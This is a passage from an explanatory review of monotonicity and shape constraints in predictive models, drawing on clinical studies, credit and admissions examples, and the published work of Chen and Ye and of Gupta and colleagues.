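Retraining on fresh samples can help separate the two, because a reversal that appears every time suggests a pattern in the records, while one that comes and goes suggests underspecification. The prostate study has some evidence of both. The predictions of the constrained and unconstrained models moved closer together as the training sets grew, but then the difference leveled off. A difference caused only by noise should have kept shrinking, so some of the reversals may reflect real patterns in the records.

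### Showing clinicians both models

Clinicians who know the right direction may still not recognize a model that violates it. Vallon and colleagues tested this with six clinicians and 216 patients, 36 per clinician. For each patient, the clinician saw two charts, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained one, and chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed.

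The charts showed the five features with the largest SHAP values. A SHAP value measures how much one feature contributed to one prediction, using a rule from cooperative game theory. For example, a chart might show how much a patient's age lowered predicted survival compared with the average prediction.

The clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two models' SHAP values differed more. Each extra unit of difference raised the odds by about 34% (log-odds coefficient 0.29, p = 0.031). The researchers see this as first evidence that clinicians' choices could one day help train such models.

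But the clinicians chose the constrained model for only 47.7% of patients (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance, even though the researchers had selected pairs of models with unusually large differences. Their confidence averaged about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose. The experiment therefore doesn't show that clinicians prefer constrained models or can reliably identify them. Because only one clinician judged each patient, it also can't show whether clinicians would have agreed with one another.

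The charts may partly explain this. A SHAP value describes a patient's actual stage and doesn't show what the model would predict at the next stage, so a clinician who knows exactly how stage should affect survival could still have no way to see the violation.

### A model that learned the wrong direction

In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) took their directions from published risk systems. They studied bladder cancer that has not reached the muscle of the bladder wall, a form that often returns after treatment. Their data came from BOXIT, a British trial at 51 sites, and covered 435 patients, 153 of whom had a recurrence. They fitted XGBoost models with 18 features and, for seven of them, required that predicted risk never fall as the feature got worse.

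They divided the patients into five parts in ten ways and left out one part at a time, which gave 50 training sets. On each set, they trained one model with constraints and one without. They then moved one feature at a time to the next-worse value in the data, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the patient's predicted risk fell. The table gives the results for the unconstrained models, along with the correlation between each feature and its SHAP values in both kinds of model.

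| Feature made worse | Predicted risk fell | Largest fall (percentage points) | SHAP correlation, unconstrained | SHAP correlation, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 | −0.66 | +0.67 |
| Tumor stage | 74.3% | 21.8 | −0.85 | +0.88 |
| Tumor grade | 74.3% | 17.5 | −0.78 | +0.91 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 | +0.34 | +0.91 |
| Tumor diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 | +0.87 | +0.92 |
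| Number of tumors | 19.7% | 11.9 | +0.84 | +0.87 |
| Earlier recurrence rate | 7.6% | 10.8 | +0.78 | +0.79 |

Without constraints, predicted risk fell in 47.5% of these comparisons, averaged over the seven features. The worst feature was carcinoma in situ, a flat and aggressive cancer in the bladder lining. With constraints, predicted risk never fell, as the method guarantees. The average AUC was 0.723 with constraints and 0.718 without, a difference easily explained by chance. With logistic regression, predicted risk also fell in 41.1% of comparisons.

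Abbas and colleagues conclude that SHAP did not reveal the problem. The usual SHAP chart did not, because it ranks features by the size of their effects, and stage and carcinoma in situ were not in the top ten for either kind of model. But the correlations in the table have the wrong sign for the three worst features, so an analyst who checked the signs would have found the problem. This check would have missed the number of tumors, whose correlation was strongly positive even though a fifth of the comparisons went the wrong way, because a correlation describes the overall trend and can miss local dips.

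### Whether the patients themselves were the cause

For stage, the inversion the model learned was already in the trial's records. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at stage Ta (confined to the lining), 28.4% at T1 (grown into the layer beneath) and 18.8% at Tis (carcinoma in situ), which the study treats as the worst of the three.

The number of tumors was different, because patients with more tumors did have more recurrences. Abbas and colleagues treat the reversals for this feature as decisive evidence that the model did more than copy an inverted trend in the patient data. The reversals do suggest a second cause, but noise is enough to explain them. By the sample-size standard the researchers used, a model with 18 features needs 1,454 patients, more than three times as many as they had. The overall trend also doesn't show what happens when only the number of tumors changes.

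For stage, the researchers think treatment is the most likely explanation. In *Effects of Bladder Cancer on UK Healthcare Costs*, Cox, Saramago and colleagues (2020) report that the trial recommended six weekly doses of mitomycin, a chemotherapy drug, for intermediate-risk patients and three years of BCG, which stimulates the immune system, for high-risk patients. More effective treatment could have made recurrence less common in the advanced cases than in the milder ones. However, Abbas and colleagues could not test this because they had no measure of treatment that was sufficiently independent of severity.

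They rule out selection bias because the inversion also appeared among all 472 patients in the trial, before they excluded 37 with short follow-up. This shows that the exclusion didn't cause the inversion, but the trial itself admitted only people at intermediate or high risk, so someone with a low-stage tumor probably needed another reason for concern to be included. According to Cox and colleagues, 51% of the intermediate-risk patients had a history of this type of bladder cancer, compared with 28% of the high-risk patients. The low-stage patients may therefore have been unusually prone to recurrence. The model included earlier recurrences, but this may not have fully corrected for the difference.

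The required direction could also be wrong for this outcome. Abbas and colleagues cite evidence that, among patients on long-term BCG, stage and grade predict progression and death, while earlier recurrences and the number of tumors predict recurrence. The older risk tables come from patients who did not have long-term BCG. Clinicians may be right that a higher stage is more dangerous but wrong that it makes the cancer more likely to return. In a second British trial, T1 patients again had fewer recurrences than Ta patients, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't identify the cause.

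The constraints nearly eliminated the three most inverted features from the model's predictions, rather than making it predict more risk for worse cancer. Carcinoma in situ typically ranked last of 18 features in importance, stage 17th and grade 15th, and other features made up for the lost information. The researchers consider this near-removal safer than an inverted effect, which might not hold in a clinic that treats patients differently.

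Some of the inversion may remain through those other features, as with Caruana's duplicated feature. The researchers removed several features that could have bypassed the constraints, but they kept the one recording whether a patient had received an initial course of treatment. Their test holds treatment fixed, so it can't detect an inversion that works through treatment.

### When clinicians and records disagree

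In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) used disagreements between clinicians and data to look for mistakes in both. They trained boosted trees on 24,508 intensive-care cases and extracted 126 rules, each describing a group of patients by a few features. Fifteen clinicians, taking about 41 minutes on average, then rated each group's risk of death compared with the average, without seeing the actual death rates. Their ratings generally agreed with the data, so the researchers concentrated on the rules with the largest differences.

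One disagreement between the clinicians and the data came from a coding error. Patients with low scores on a scale of consciousness died less often than the clinicians expected, because the hospital had given the lowest score to patients with breathing tubes, whom staff could not assess. Among patients with low scores, 19% of those with tubes died, compared with 28% of those without.

Another involved blood oxygen, which was missing for 54% of patients. The researchers had filled the gaps with the average. Most patients with a measurement had a breathing tube and most of the rest did not, so the model was partly using the oxygen value as a proxy for having a tube. Among patients with high oxygen values, 13% of those with tubes died, compared with 4.6% of those without.

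The clinicians were wrong about other risks, overestimating the risk for patients over 80 in otherwise fairly good condition and underestimating the danger of high levels of urea and bilirubin in the blood. If a developer had turned all their judgments into constraints, the model would have made the same mistakes.

Removing the rules with the most disagreement reduced performance on test data from the original source but improved it on a recoded version of the same patients' records and on new patients from the following four years. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made performance worse again. Specialists' knowledge was thus most useful for filtering out suspicious patterns, but filtering too strictly discarded real information.

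### Letting software choose the direction

Some software chooses directions automatically. H2O's Driverless AI calculates each feature's correlation with the outcome, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how well a straight line describes the relationship. According to H2O's *Features configuration* page, the software applies an increasing constraint when the correlation is above 0.1 and a decreasing constraint when it is below −0.1. It does this by default when the user sets interpretability to 7 or higher, but users can specify their own directions. In H2O's open-source library, users must supply each direction themselves, according to its *monotone_constraints* page.

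The correlation between a feature and an outcome compares different people, so its sign can be the opposite of the feature's all-else-equal effect. This can happen because of confounding, where another feature affects both. Suppose a lender allows people with high incomes to borrow more.

| Income | Borrowers with low debt | Default rate | Borrowers with high debt | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
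| Low | 900 | 30% | 100 | 40% |
| High | 100 | 5% | 900 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 27.5% | 1,000 | 13% |

Within each income group, borrowers with more debt default more often. Overall, high-debt borrowers default less often than low-debt borrowers because most of them have high incomes. The correlation between debt and default is −0.18, so the software would require that predicted risk never rise with debt. An unconstrained model that included income could have learned that risk rises with debt within each group. The best model that obeys the automatic constraint has to ignore debt and predict a default risk of 31% for every low-income borrower and 9.5% for every high-income borrower.

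The bladder trial is a real example of the danger. With stages coded as 0, 1 and 2, the reported recurrence rates give a correlation of −0.20 between stage and recurrence. An automatic rule with a threshold of 0.1 would have guaranteed this inversion in the model instead of detecting it.

Lower thresholds can also lead the software to impose a direction based only on noise. H2O's guide to monotonicity constraints recommends 0.01 for a fully monotone model, and the ready-made recipe on the *Experiment configuration* page uses the same value. With 10,000 loans, a feature unrelated to default would exceed that threshold by chance about a third of the time.

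### Risks that fall and then rise

Correlation also works badly for U-shaped effects. Suppose a car insurer has equal numbers of drivers at five ages, and both the youngest and the oldest have many accidents.

| Age | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accident risk | 12% | 6% | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| Closest curve that never falls | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 12% |

The correlation between age and accidents is zero, so the software would correctly leave age unconstrained. But H2O's recommended settings for a fully monotone model also drop features with correlations below the threshold, which would remove age from the insurer's model. A specialist who thought only of elderly drivers might require risk to rise with age. The closest fit would then understate the risk at age 20 by 5 percentage points and overstate it at age 50 by 3.

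If the insurer knows where the curve turns, it can replace age with two features, the number of years below 50 and the number of years above 50, and require risk to rise with both. The prediction can then only fall until 50 and rise afterwards. The insurer has to leave out the original age feature, because the model could otherwise use it to produce a curve that breaks this pattern. The turning point is an assumption, and it may differ between groups of drivers.

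Some U-shaped effects become monotone in a narrower population. The prostate study included only patients aged 40 or older, for whom it is reasonable to expect survival to fall with age. The same direction might be wrong in a hospital model that also covers newborns.

### Predicting outcomes and deciding who needs care

Even with perfect data and well-informed specialists, two opposite directions can both be right because they are answers to different questions. Suppose a treatment reduces the risk of death by three quarters, and doctors give it to most patients with severe disease but few with mild disease. Treated patients could then die more often than untreated ones, even though the treatment lowers their risk.

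| Condition | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Share treated | Risk under present care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 5% | 10% | 18.5% |
| Severe | 40% | 10% | 90% | 13% |

A hospital that wants to predict how many patients will die under present care should use the last column, where risk falls with severity. A doctor deciding whom to treat needs the risk without treatment, which rises with severity. Training a model on ordinary hospital records and forcing its predictions to rise with severity doesn't recover the untreated risks. With equal numbers of mild and severe cases, the best constrained model predicts about 16% for everyone, which is wrong for both purposes.

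In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) distinguish four meanings of a patient's risk. It can be the risk of the event regardless of later treatment, the risk of either the event or starting treatment, the risk of the event before any treatment starts, or the risk of the event if treatment never starts. They argue that only the last can inform a decision to start treatment. Estimating it requires data on everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome.

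QRISK3 is a British model that predicts a person's risk of heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers excluded people who were already taking statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, but ignored whether the others started taking them later. If statins work, the predictions are lower than the risk without statins, and a doctor who confuses the two may treat too few people. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that offering treatment to people with high scores assumes that the score is their risk without treatment.

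In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) object to a claim that models without a causal basis may be futile or harmful. They argue that a clinical prediction model is meant to estimate the probability of an outcome from a patient's features, whether or not those features cause it. For such a model, a surprising direction may be correct, and a constraint against it could make the predictions worse. But as *From algorithms to action* explains, these predictions assume that doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions as before.

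Even the risk without treatment can mislead decisions about whom to treat, because the patients with the worst outlook are not always those whom treatment helps most, or least. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical center that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To avoid overtreatment, the center decides to reserve the therapy for those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but those tumors respond better to radiotherapy.

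Suppose half of a center's patients have slow-growing tumors and a 60% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumors and a 40% chance with radiotherapy or 20% without. While everyone receives radiotherapy, average survival is 50%, and a model that predicts survival from tumor growth rate has an AUC of 0.60. After the center stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumors, average survival falls to 40%, but AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A monotonicity constraint that makes predicted survival fall as growth rate rises would be correct both before and after the change. To decide who should receive radiotherapy, the center needs to predict its benefit, which increases with growth rate.

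The same issue affects Koklev's requirement that risk rise with a customer's credit limit. The requirement suits decisions about whose limit to raise, since raising a customer's limit may make default more likely. But Koklev tested the model on how well it predicted defaults under customers' existing limits.

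## What a direction for each feature leaves open

If a lender has chosen every direction correctly and its software enforces them for every input, no applicant can lower their predicted risk by borrowing more while everything else stays the same. The guarantee doesn't determine how groups of people compare on average, which of two features counts for more, or how large any effect is. It also doesn't determine whether predicted risk rises or falls when an applicant's debt and income both rise.

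### Group averages can run the other way

Suppose a college scores applicants from 0 to 1 and requires that, all else equal, applicants from poorer schools never score lower than those from richer ones. The only other feature, x, is 1 for applicants with strong grades and 0 for everyone else.

| Group | Share with x = 1 | Score if x = 1 | Score if x = 0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (richer schools) | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
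| 1 (poorer schools) | 20% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 |

An applicant from a poorer school always scores 0.1 higher than an applicant with the same grades from a richer school, so the model obeys the constraint. But applicants from poorer schools score 0.26 lower on average, because far fewer of them have strong grades. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Wang and Gupta use a similar example to show that a model can be monotonic in a group feature even when the groups' average scores don't follow the same order.

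They also prove a limit on how far the averages can be reversed. Let p₀(x) and p₁(x) be the shares of the two groups that have record x, and let C be the largest value of p₀(x)/p₁(x). In the example, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for strong grades and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the rest, so C is 4. If no score is negative, group 0's average can be at most C times group 1's. The proof is one line:

Σ f(x, 0)p₀(x) ≤ Σ f(x, 1)p₀(x) = Σ f(x, 1)[p₀(x)/p₁(x)]p₁(x) ≤ C Σ f(x, 1)p₁(x).

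The first step holds because the model never scores group 1 lower at the same x, and the last step replaces every ratio with the largest one. The values are 0.68 ≤ 0.78 ≤ 1.68, where 0.78 is the average group 1 would have if its grades were distributed like group 0's.

A limit of 1.68 is useless when no score can exceed 1. The bound is informative only if the groups have similar records. With C = 1.1, group 0's average score could be at most 10% higher than the other group's. Adding features can raise C but never lower it, because C is set by the combination of features on which the groups differ most. If some combination occurs only in group 0, there is no bound. Wang and Gupta derive another bound for yes-or-no decisions, but calculating it requires the records of the people the model accepts in each group, and anyone who has those can compare the acceptance rates directly.

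Wang and Gupta prove a limited result on whether imposing monotonicity can make a gap between groups worse. The monotone projection of a model is the closest model that obeys the constraint, and they show that projection never increases the average violation between neighboring groups, such as successive levels of poverty. When the differences between neighbors are added up, all groups except the first and last cancel out, so the theorem is about the richest and poorest groups only. It holds because projection never raises scores at the lowest level of poverty or lowers them at the highest.

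Gaps involving the groups in between can grow. Suppose applicants with one kind of record score 3, 1 and 0.5 at three rising levels of poverty, and everyone else scores 0. The closest scores that never fall as poverty rises are 1.5 at all three levels. If 90% of the middle group has that record, but only 10% of each of the other groups does, the middle group's lead in average score over the poorest group grows from 0.85 to 1.2, the same gaps as in Wang and Gupta's own counterexample. The theorem also doesn't directly cover constraints imposed during training, which can change the rest of the model.

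In the school funding experiment, the constraints reduced the gaps. The table shows the largest gap in selection rates in favor of a less poor group, in percentage points, first among all requests and then among those that actually earned the "exciting" label.

| Features in the model | Requests compared | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Labeled exciting | 0.71 | 0.04 |
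| 28 | All | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 28 | Labeled exciting | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Of the two models, only the one with 28 features had real predictive power, and its gap among deserving requests hardly changed. Wang and Gupta think the improvement was smaller because the bounds weaken as features are added, which fits the behavior of C.

Equal averages don't imply monotonicity either. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team that accepts every man above a certain height and every woman below it. If men and women had the same range of heights and the cutoff were the median, the team would accept half of each group. Yet it would reject every woman above the cutoff while accepting men of the same height, and reject every man below the cutoff while accepting women of the same height.

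### Which of two features counts for more

Credit files often count short and long payment delays separately. Both counts should raise the predicted risk, but a lender would usually also want a long delay to raise it at least as much as a short one, and setting a direction for each count doesn't ensure that.

Chen and Ye's *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* calls this kind of requirement pairwise monotonicity and defines a strong and a weak version. Let a be the more serious feature, b the less serious one and x everything else. Under strong pairwise monotonicity,

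f(a + c, b, x) ≥ f(a, b + c, x) for every a, b, x and every c > 0.

Adding to the serious count must always matter at least as much as adding the same amount to the other count. Weak pairwise monotonicity requires this only when the two counts start equal. It therefore compares cases in which the counts are swapped, such as a borrower with three long delays and one short one against a borrower with one long delay and three short ones.

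In *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020) proposed the strong version first, under the name "monotonic dominance", for any feature that should matter more than another. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) introduced the weak version for late payments, on the principle that, for the same number of late payments, longer delays should worsen the score more.

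The right version depends on the subject. Chen and Ye require the strong version for felonies over misdemeanors because they consider one more felony worse than one more misdemeanor, whatever the person's record. They require only the weak version for recent late payments over old ones because the effect of another late payment depends on how many there already are. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) gives an example from university admissions. Even if mathematics matters more than verbal ability, a student with a strong math score and a very weak verbal score may gain more by improving the verbal score, which a strong constraint would forbid.

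The two common reasons for such an order are severity and time. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* argues that old mistakes should never count for more than recent ones, even if the data suggest otherwise, because people need a chance to improve. This reason is moral, so a model's accuracy on past cases can't refute it.

Noise can easily reverse a pairwise order. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* simulates an outcome equal to 1.2 log(10 + x₁) + log(10 + x₂) plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are counts that average 0.5 and 0.4. Across 1,000 samples of 10,000 cases each, the average outcomes broke the direction of x₁ in 5.4% of samples, the direction of x₂ in 21.6%, and the weak pairwise order in 69.2%. The last figure is high partly because the two effects are nearly the same size, and it comes from a single choice of settings. The true function itself satisfies only the weak version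 of the order, because the slope of x₁ is 0.086 when x₁ is 4, while the slope of x₂ is 0.1 when x₂ is 0.

Requiring some features to count for more than others can improve predictions when that order is true. Gupta and colleagues (2020) forecast weekly sales of 811 products from sales in up to ten earlier weeks. As they added weeks, their unconstrained model fitted the training data better and the test data worse. Requiring that higher past sales never lower the forecast reduced this overfitting, and requiring recent weeks to count for more than older ones reduced it further.

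### A model that rewards paying later

Chen and Ye use a small invented example to show how a model can fit all its data, obey the direction set for both features and still get a trade-off wrong. In the example, a short delay lasts 30 to 59 days and a long one more than 60. Nobody in the training data has had one short delay and one long one.

| Long delays | Short delays | In the data? | True risk | Additive model |
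|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 2 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The additive model adds 0.3 to the predicted risk for a first long delay and 0.1 for a second. For short delays, it adds 0.2 and 0.1. Its predictions are exact for every borrower in the data, but it gives a borrower with one delay of each kind a risk of 0.5 and a borrower with two long delays a risk of only 0.4. Someone who has had one long delay and is now a month behind on another payment could lower the predicted risk by waiting until that delay becomes long too.

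Neither feature's direction constraint rules this out, because each applies only when the other features stay fixed, and waiting raises the count of long delays while lowering the count of short ones. The additive model also satisfies weak pairwise monotonicity, because each long delay adds at least as much as the corresponding short one (the first long delay against the first short one, and so on). Only strong pairwise monotonicity requires a second long delay to add at least as much as a first short one.

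An analyst who tested for interactions by comparing accuracy would conclude that none was needed, because the additive model already fits perfectly. Chen and Ye warn that more data might never reveal the fault, because borrowers would learn to avoid having one delay of each kind. Their explanation assumes that borrowers know how the model scores them, but the fault would stay hidden if such records were rare for any reason.

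### When an additive model cannot comply

The obvious repair is to demand strong pairwise monotonicity and keep the model additive. Chen and Ye prove that this often fails. Write the part of the model that depends on the two features as g(a) + h(b), with both curves smooth. The slope g′ doesn't depend on b, and h′ doesn't depend on a, so the strong version requires

g′(s) ≥ h′(t) for every s and every t.

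Suppose the effect of long delays levels off completely at some point s*, so that g′(s*) = 0. Then h′(t) ≤ 0 for every t. But more short delays must never lower the risk, so h′(t) ≥ 0. Therefore h′ is zero everywhere, and short delays have no effect on the model's prediction.

Even if every additional long delay has some effect, the curve for short delays can never be steeper than the flattest part of the curve for long delays. In the example, the second long delay adds 0.1, so an additive model that gets long delays right can't add more than 0.1 for any short delay, although the first short delay should add 0.2. Effects that shrink like this are common, and they can make a ban on interactions conflict with a sensible rule about trade-offs. Chen and Ye conclude that features with a strong order and diminishing effects must interact in the model even when the data show no sign of an interaction.

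Gupta and colleagues (2020) ran into the same difficulty, noting that an additive model under monotonic dominance could not learn anything like log a and log b. They proposed a looser rule, range dominance, which requires only that moving the more important feature from its lowest to its highest value change the prediction more than moving the other feature across its own range. This rule allows curves that level off, but it would not have caught the late-payment fault. The additive model satisfies it because long delays change the risk by up to 0.4 and short ones by up to 0.3.

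This example has a simpler solution. Each short delay counts as one point and each long delay as two, and a single curve converts the total into a risk, with heights of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 at 0 to 4 points. This reproduces every true value in the table. The strong order holds automatically because a long delay always adds more points than a short one and the curve never falls. The drawback is that two short delays always count the same as one long one, which may not be true of real borrowers.

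### Grouping the features that have an order

Chen and Ye's own remedy is more flexible. They put all the features linked by a strong order into one small neural network, so that those features can interact. They also add any feature that has a weak order relative to one in the group, and give each remaining feature its own curve. During training, they penalize slopes that break a direction or a pairwise order, and raise the penalties until no violations remain at the points they check.

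They tested this on Give Me Some Credit, using counts of payments that were 30–59, 60–89 and 90 or more days late, and on the Florida reoffending data, using juvenile charges. They compared the results with those of an additive network under the weak order. Values are in log-odds, and higher values mean more risk.

| Record | Additive, weak order | Grouped, strong order |
|---|---|---|
| One delay of each length | 3.9 | 3.1 |
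| Two delays of 60–89 days and one of 90 or more | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| One felony and one misdemeanor | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Two felonies | 0.37 | 0.54 |

Under the additive credit model, a borrower in the first row who extended the shortest delay by a month would move to the second row and cut the predicted odds of default by about 39%. The additive reoffending model predicts a lower risk for two felonies than for a felony and a misdemeanor. Chen and Ye worry that this could tempt someone to commit the worse crime. That incentive is much less plausible than the one to pay late, but the unequal treatment is still objectionable.

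The grouped models removed both reversals, partly by producing ties. For borrowers with no delay of 90 days or more, one delay of either shorter kind adds 1.7, and any two add 2.3. Waiting from day 59 to day 60 no longer helps these borrowers, but it doesn't hurt them either. The tie is odd, because the additive model added 0.8 for a single delay of the shorter of these two kinds and 1.4 for one of the longer. Perhaps the networks, each with one hidden layer of two neurons, were too small to do better.

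AUC barely differed between the models. On the credit data, it was 0.802 for the grouped model, 0.800 for the additive model with the weak order and 0.795 for an unrestricted network. On the reoffending data, it was 0.719, 0.717 and 0.719 respectively. The unrestricted networks had only two hidden neurons, so they are a modest benchmark, although Chen and Ye report no obvious gain from trying up to 20. All the results come from a single split of each data set.

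In a third test, on 299 heart-failure patients, all the features with a pairwise order were yes-or-no. The researchers required anemia, high blood pressure and diabetes each to raise the predicted risk of death at least as much as smoking. Weak and strong orders are identical for such features because each can change only once, and the model can stay additive. Without constraints, the model predicted that high blood pressure and diabetes lowered the risk of death. With the constraints, the error rate fell from 18.9% to 17.6%, which matches one fewer mistake among 74 test patients.

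The method relies on penalties, which, like all soft constraints, discourage violations but don't rule them out. Chen and Ye acknowledge that they can't yet certify the result for continuous features, but small counts are easier to check. Chen and Ye capped each count of late payments at four, so the group has only 125 possible combinations, and a program could compare all of them.

### Constant, sudden and runaway predictions

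Directions and pairwise orders don't specify how large an effect should be. All three of these loan models satisfy the rule that predicted risk never falls as debt rises.

| Debt-to-income ratio | 20% | 40% | 60% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model with a jump | 5% | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| Runaway model | 7% | 16% | 19% | 99% |

Ordinary testing would probably expose the constant model, which can't rank anyone. It might expose the jump too, if enough borrowers have ratios around 50%. But if no past borrower had a ratio above 60%, no test on past data can check the last column.

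How a model behaves beyond the range of its training data depends mainly on its type. Boosted trees predict the same risk for every ratio beyond their last split, while a linear model continues at the same slope. The lattice models that Gupta, Bahri and colleagues describe in *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization* replace any value outside a feature's stated range with the nearest value inside it, so their predictions also go flat. A flat prediction is less alarming than one that keeps rising, but it assigns the same risk to a borrower whose annual payments exceed their income as to one whose payments are 60% of it.

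Constraints can also flatten a curve where the data are thin. Chen and Ye capped juvenile charges at three because the constrained curves would otherwise have been flat and useless. Even so, their grouped reoffending model predicts 0.55 or 0.56 for every record with three or more charges, whether those are three misdemeanors or three of each kind of offense.

Diminishing returns, the best-known further constraint on shape, requires a rising curve to get no steeper as the feature increases. Gupta and colleagues (2018) give the example of a renter who much prefers an apartment of 60 square meters to one of 50, but cares less about the difference between 90 and 100. For a curve made of straight segments, the rule is a list of simple inequalities requiring each segment's slope to be at most the slope of the one before. The constraint also has a version for decreasing curves. If the curve shows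 how a shop's waiting time falls as cashiers are added, each extra cashier must save no more time than the last.

Requiring the curve to rise and never steepen rules out most jumps and limits extrapolation. Suppose a model's log-odds of default are −1.7 at a debt ratio of 40% and −1.5 at 50% (risks of about 15% and 18%). Under the constraint, the log-odds can then gain at most 0.2 for every further 10 points of debt. At 120% they lie between −1.5 and −0.1, so the risk is between 18% and about 48%, and 99% is impossible. But a constant model still complies, and so does any compliant model with every effect multiplied by ten. The limit also depends on the assumption that the true curve never steepens. If debt becomes much more dangerous once payments exceed income, the constraint will keep the model from fitting that increase.

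There is little evidence that constraining how the slope changes, as well as its direction, improves accuracy. Gupta and colleagues (2018) predicted car sales from price with 109 training examples. Requiring sales to fall with price, and to fall less steeply at higher prices, gave an average squared error of 10,593 on 32 test cases, compared with 10,727 when only the direction was constrained and 10,931 for an unconstrained network. For sales of jigsaw puzzles, the extra constraint again helped the lattice models slightly, but the unconstrained network had an error of 5,652, against 6,927 for the best constrained model. Economists also want the constraint because a production function without it has no sensible economic interpretation. For this reason, Wei et al. (2026) build it into deep networks that estimate how much a firm can produce.

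Limiting the slope controls the size of an effect more directly. Curmei and Hall (2020), in *Shape-Constrained Regression using Sum of Squares Polynomials*, fit polynomials whose derivatives stay within chosen bounds. A minimum slope above zero would exclude the constant model, and a maximum would exclude the jump. Their constraints hold only within a stated range for each feature, so they don't restrict extrapolation beyond it. The networks that Nolte and colleagues built for particle physics also cap the slope. In both cases someone has to supply the limits, and a loan officer who is certain that debt raises risk may not know by how much.

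Narayan and Zhao offer an option that needs no such limits. They penalize differences between neighboring heights on a curve, which makes it flatter, or differences between neighboring changes in height, which makes it straighter. These penalties discourage jumps but still allow them.

### Changes in several features at once

In the late-payment example, a payment that stays overdue leaves one count and enters the next, so two features change together. Many changes in people's lives affect more than one feature at once, and the all-else-equal comparison may then describe something that no applicant can do.

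Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, discuss an applicant who could get credit with a higher income or a longer time in the same job. Suppose a model adds one point for every $1,000 of annual income and two points for every year in the current job, and an applicant with four years in a job is five points short. If nothing else changes, $5,000 more income is enough. But if the applicant changes employers to get a raise, even $6,000 more lowers the score, because the six points gained don't make up for the eight lost. Staying two more years and getting a $1,000 raise would add exactly the five points needed.

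If a model's prediction increases with each of two features, and one feature rises while the other falls, the monotonicity constraints don't determine whether the prediction goes up or down. That depends on the sizes of the two effects, which are estimated from the data. A pairwise order, which requires one feature to count for more than the other, helps only if the two have comparable units. For example, deciding whether one more year in a job should count for more than one more dollar of income requires choosing an exchange rate between years and dollars.

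Changing several features together sometimes moves the output in an obvious direction, and a developer can impose that direction on the model. Gupta and colleagues (2020) call this joint monotonicity. For a fixed floor area, an extra bedroom may lower a house's price because it makes the rooms smaller, so the number of bedrooms has no agreed direction on its own. But a house that gains a bedroom and enough space to hold it should be worth more. Their other example is a hotel whose profit is 5ab − 2a + 9b, where a is the number of beds and b is the number of guests. An extra bed lowers the profit when there are no guests, but adding one bed and one guest together always raises it.

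Constraints on single features don't always carry over to changes in several features at once. Suppose a model scores a party by multiplying the number of guests by the number of bottles of wine. With the wine fixed, each extra guest adds as much as the last, which is the most the diminishing-returns rule allows. The same is true of wine with the guests fixed. Yet going from 10 of each to 20 of each quadruples the score, from 100 to 400. Gupta and colleagues (2018) distinguish diminishing returns in each feature separately from a joint version that also covers guests and wine rising together. They found it harder to decide when the joint version is justified.

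A developer can also constrain how one feature changes another's effect. For example, Narayan and Zhao want a coffee shop's average rating to matter more when it has many reviews. In a smooth model, this constraint fixes the sign of the mixed second derivative, which a ban on interactions would set to zero. It is useful to a developer who knows the direction of an interaction and wants to restrict it without banning it.

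Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested several of these constraints by predicting how many times people had installed apps from Google's Play Store. When they trained on family apps and tested on all other categories, adding range dominance to the directions lowered the average squared error from 1.276 to 1.250. When they split the apps at random instead, adding it made no difference. This would be expected if such constraints help mainly with cases unlike the training data, but the researchers tried several pairs of features and reported the orders that worked best. They also found strict dominance and joint monotonicity hard to use because both restricted the curves too much.

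None of these constraints makes a prediction a claim about cause and effect. Suppose people with savings accounts default less often because cautious people open them. A lender can correctly require that a savings account never raise the predicted risk. But an applicant who opens one on the lender's advice gets a better score without becoming more cautious. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming a model as a special case of this gap between changing a feature and changing what it stands for. They argue that closing the gap requires features that help cause the outcome.

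Requiring a model to rank features in a set order may even make it look more causal than it is. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* includes a model of survival after lung cancer surgery that, without constraints, ranked an ordinary cough as a worse sign than coughing up blood or struggling to breathe. Imposing the sensible order makes the curves look medically plausible. But neither version predicted any of the 16 deaths among the 117 test patients, and the curves don't show how much curing a cough would improve a patient's chances of survival.

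## Whether constrained models are easier to audit

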